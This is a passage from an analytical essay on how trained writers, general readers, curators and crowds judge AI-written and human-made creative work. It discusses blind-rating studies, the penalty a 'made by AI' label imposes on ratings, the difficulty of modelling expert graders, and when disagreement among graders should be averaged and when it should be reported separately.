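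Loyalty to their own profession doesn't explain the trained writers' verdicts, because they later preferred AI to their peers' work. Since the judging was blind, a general preference for human writers could explain their first verdicts only if they recognised AI in the first round and not in the second. They may well have, since the early AI excerpts were so easy to detect. Some of the change between the rounds could therefore be due to a prejudice against AI that no longer affected the writers' verdicts once they couldn't tell which excerpts were AI.

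The comparison put the human writers at a disadvantage. Each fine-tuned model had learned from everything published by the author being imitated, while the writers had 20 passages and a description. Few of the writers imitate others for a living, and the study provides little evidence of how readers would compare AI prose with what these writers produce in their own voice. A 450-word excerpt also doesn't show whether a writer can sustain a plot. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one excerpt, which was compared with three human ones, so the second round rests on 30 pieces of AI prose.

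Agreement within each group differed even more than preference. For quality in the second round, kappa was 0.67 among trained writers and 0.12 among general readers. Given how often each group chose AI, these values imply that two writers picked the same excerpt in about 84% of comparisons, and two general readers in about 63%. Although the writers chose AI in 58% of comparisons overall, they mostly agreed on which comparisons it had won. The general readers leaned toward AI almost regardless of the excerpts.

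Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among general readers to their diverse tastes. That may be right, but people paid about $15 an hour to read passages also skim. Showing the same readers some of the pairs again a few weeks later would separate differences in taste from noise.

The article cites a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-written passages. The large sample makes the margin of error tiny, but people who choose to take a quiz about AI writing are an unusual sample of the public. The quiz also reports one figure for all readers, so it doesn't show whether novelists and casual readers had different preferences.

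### Curators, critics and crowds

Researchers studying AI art have mostly recruited members of the public, so no comparable experiment with professional curators is as well known. The case for curators rests on their experience of evaluating art. A curator at a contemporary art museum may look at thousands of works a year and choose thirty. Few artists evaluate work on that scale, and doing so gives the curator a good sense of which works are original and which only look original to someone who hasn't seen much. Curators also don't make the work, so they have less reason than artists to defend one way of making it. They come close to the philosopher David Hume's ideal judge, who is "improved by practice, perfected by comparison, and cleared of all prejudice" (quoted in Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020, *Warm, lively, rough?*).

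The last condition is the hardest to meet. Curators depend on colleagues, collectors and trustees who follow the same fashions, and a curator at an institution that has spent ten years building a collection of conceptual art may be embarrassed by a well-painted landscape. In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon rejected Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, which now hangs in the Musée d'Orsay. Even a curator who isn't an artist may also have a stake in artists whose work the museum already owns.

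Specialists' taste can also differ widely from the public's. Kaufman and colleagues describe research on films in which professional critics' ratings correlated at 0.72 with IMDb users' ratings, but at only 0.43 with college students'. They also describe a study by Paul Hekkert and Piet van Wieringen in which experts and novices tended to agree about some figurative art but differed widely in how much they liked abstract paintings. People with some training fell between the two groups.

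If curators perceive something in a work that others miss, they should agree with one another more than laypeople do. Specker and colleagues tested a version of this with 50 art history students and 50 psychology students, who rated abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter on 14 scales. The participants largely agreed on whether a picture was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the other 11 scales, including how much they liked it. Knowledge of art made no significant difference. The result may not apply to curators, who have chosen far more exhibitions than art history students have, and shared taste would be hard to detect with only three fairly similar abstract works.

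Competitions provide some evidence of how professional judges respond to AI art. In 2022 Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. The judges said afterwards that they hadn't realised Midjourney was AI but would have given the picture the prize anyway. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of a photography competition. The jury gave it third place and the public voted it the winner, before the organisers disqualified it. In both cases the judges liked the picture without knowing how it was made. But these two pictures became famous because the results were surprising, so they can't show how often professional judges prefer AI art.

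Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda's 2016 study of theatre offers a better comparison of experts and crowds, though it does not involve AI. They asked experts to evaluate proposals for plays that had sought money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The experts and the crowd agreed to a significant extent about what to fund. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down. Mollick and Nanda found no difference in later success between the projects that both groups liked and those that only the crowd liked.

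The crowd in that study was spending its own money, and many backers must have been keen theatregoers or friends of the company, so they were quite different from a panel of strangers paid a few dollars to rate pictures. The result suggests that experts working alone would have rejected some good plays, so a theatre could reasonably stage a work that either group strongly supports. The result doesn't show that the crowd chooses better, because nobody can observe how an unfunded play would have done.

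### What the label "made by AI" does to a rating

All of Chakrabarty's comparisons were blind, but people in a bookshop or gallery often know who made the work. Porter and Machery's second experiment tested whether this knowledge matters. They told some participants that the poems were by people, told others that they were by AI, and told a third group nothing. Participants who believed AI had written the poems rated them lower, regardless of who had actually written them. In 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues ran a similar test with paintings. AI had made every picture, but the researchers randomly labelled some as human work. People rated those pictures higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth.

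Manav Raj, Justin Berg (who ran the circus study) and Robert Seamans have since carried out 16 experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 participants. Telling readers that AI had written a text lowered their ratings by about 6% on average, and the researchers found no reliable way to remove the effect.

An effect of that size is small compared with the difference between a good story and a bad one, but it can change which story wins when the scores are close. If an AI story averages 5.0 in a blind test and a human story 4.8, a 6% penalty lowers the AI story's score to 4.7. A researcher who wants to know whether AI can write well should hide the author, but a publisher who has to print "written with AI" on the cover should test the book with that label.

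It is debatable whether the penalty for an AI label is a bias. The same paragraph about losing a child means something different to a reader who knows it comes from a memoir. People value art partly as contact with someone who meant it, and an accurate label gives them information about that. But a label doesn't change the sentences or the brushwork, so if it makes people judge them as clumsier or less skilled, that part of the penalty is a bias. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking about craft and meaning in separate questions, and by randomly labeling both human and AI works as human or AI. Curators and writers should take part in the same experiment, because people whose income depends on human authorship may well impose a larger penalty.

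### Why experts' criteria are hard to write down

If experts' taste were stable and they could describe it, an AI model could learn it from the description and grade in their place. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts who had scored business ideas based on patents. The work is commercial, but scoring qualities such as innovativeness takes much the same kind of judgement as scoring a story's originality. The experts filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for the scores they gave several examples. The researchers then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert.

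Telling the model an expert's stated criteria, in addition to the expert's background, made its predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that part of the experts' judgement is tacit, or that the experts made up their reasons when they answered the questionnaire, which came after the scoring. The first explanation fits the Remote Labor Index's failed attempt to use rubrics. But Lin and colleagues used one small model from 2024 for all their experiments, and a stronger one might make better use of the criteria.

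The model matched experts' exact scores 36% of the time for technical validity and only 4% of the time for innovativeness. Random guessing would do better than 4% on any ordinary scale, so the model must have scored innovativeness consistently too high or too low. The result therefore reveals more about the model than about the experts, and it doesn't prove that innovativeness is a matter of taste. A better measure of how subjective each quality is would be how well the experts agreed with one another, or with their own scores when they graded the same work again.

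Some of the experts scored proposals again about three months later. They gave the same score in 37.5% of cases, a score one point lower in 25% and one point higher in 37.5%. All three percentages are multiples of an eighth, so there may have been as few as eight cases. Even so, a model that matched an expert's first scores more often than the expert's own second scores did would only be learning how the expert happened to feel that day.

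Lin and colleagues conclude that an automated grader should represent several experts' views instead of imitating a single correct one. This is sensible where the experts hold stable and different views. But if scores differ because experts change their minds, a system that presents every score as a separate perspective would make noise look like a difference of opinion.

### When to report disagreement

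Averaging is the right response to noise and the wrong one to lasting differences in taste. Chakrabarty's first round shows what it can hide. Each pair had three trained writers, who chose AI's prose 27% of the time, and 19 general readers, who chose it 57% of the time. Pooling all 22 verdicts gives

(3 × 27% + 19 × 57%) / 22 = 53%

A reader who saw only the combined figure of 53% would conclude that AI and human writers were about level, and couldn't tell which the trained writers preferred or by how much. Weighting the two groups equally gives 42%, which puts the human writers ahead. No weighting is correct, because the 53% mainly reflects how many of each kind of reader the researchers recruited. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the groups separately for their main results, but pool them when they count the authors for whom AI won. In the second round, AI won on writing quality for 28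 of 30 authors, but this mostly reflects the judgments of general readers, who made up seven in every eight readers.

Repeat ratings and the graders' backgrounds together show which treatment a disagreement calls for:

| Pattern in the grades | Likely cause | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Graders change their own verdicts | Noise | The average, from more ratings |
| Graders repeat their verdicts but differ as individuals | Private taste | The spread, including how many people love or hate the work |
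| Graders repeat their verdicts and differ by group | Different standards | A separate result for each group |
| One grader has noticed something that can be checked | Unequal information | The verdict after everyone has seen it |

If one juror points out that a supposedly new painting closely copies a 1970s album cover, the other jurors' originality scores are out of date. Averaging them with that juror's score would dilute the only one that took the copying into account.

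The spread of scores is useful because a person's taste can differ from the average. A city choosing one mural for a railway station needs a picture that few passengers will hate, so shared taste should count for most. A publisher with twenty novels on its list can include several that most people would dislike, as long as each has readers who love it. If the publisher chose all twenty by their average scores, Ben would find twenty books like story A and none like story B.
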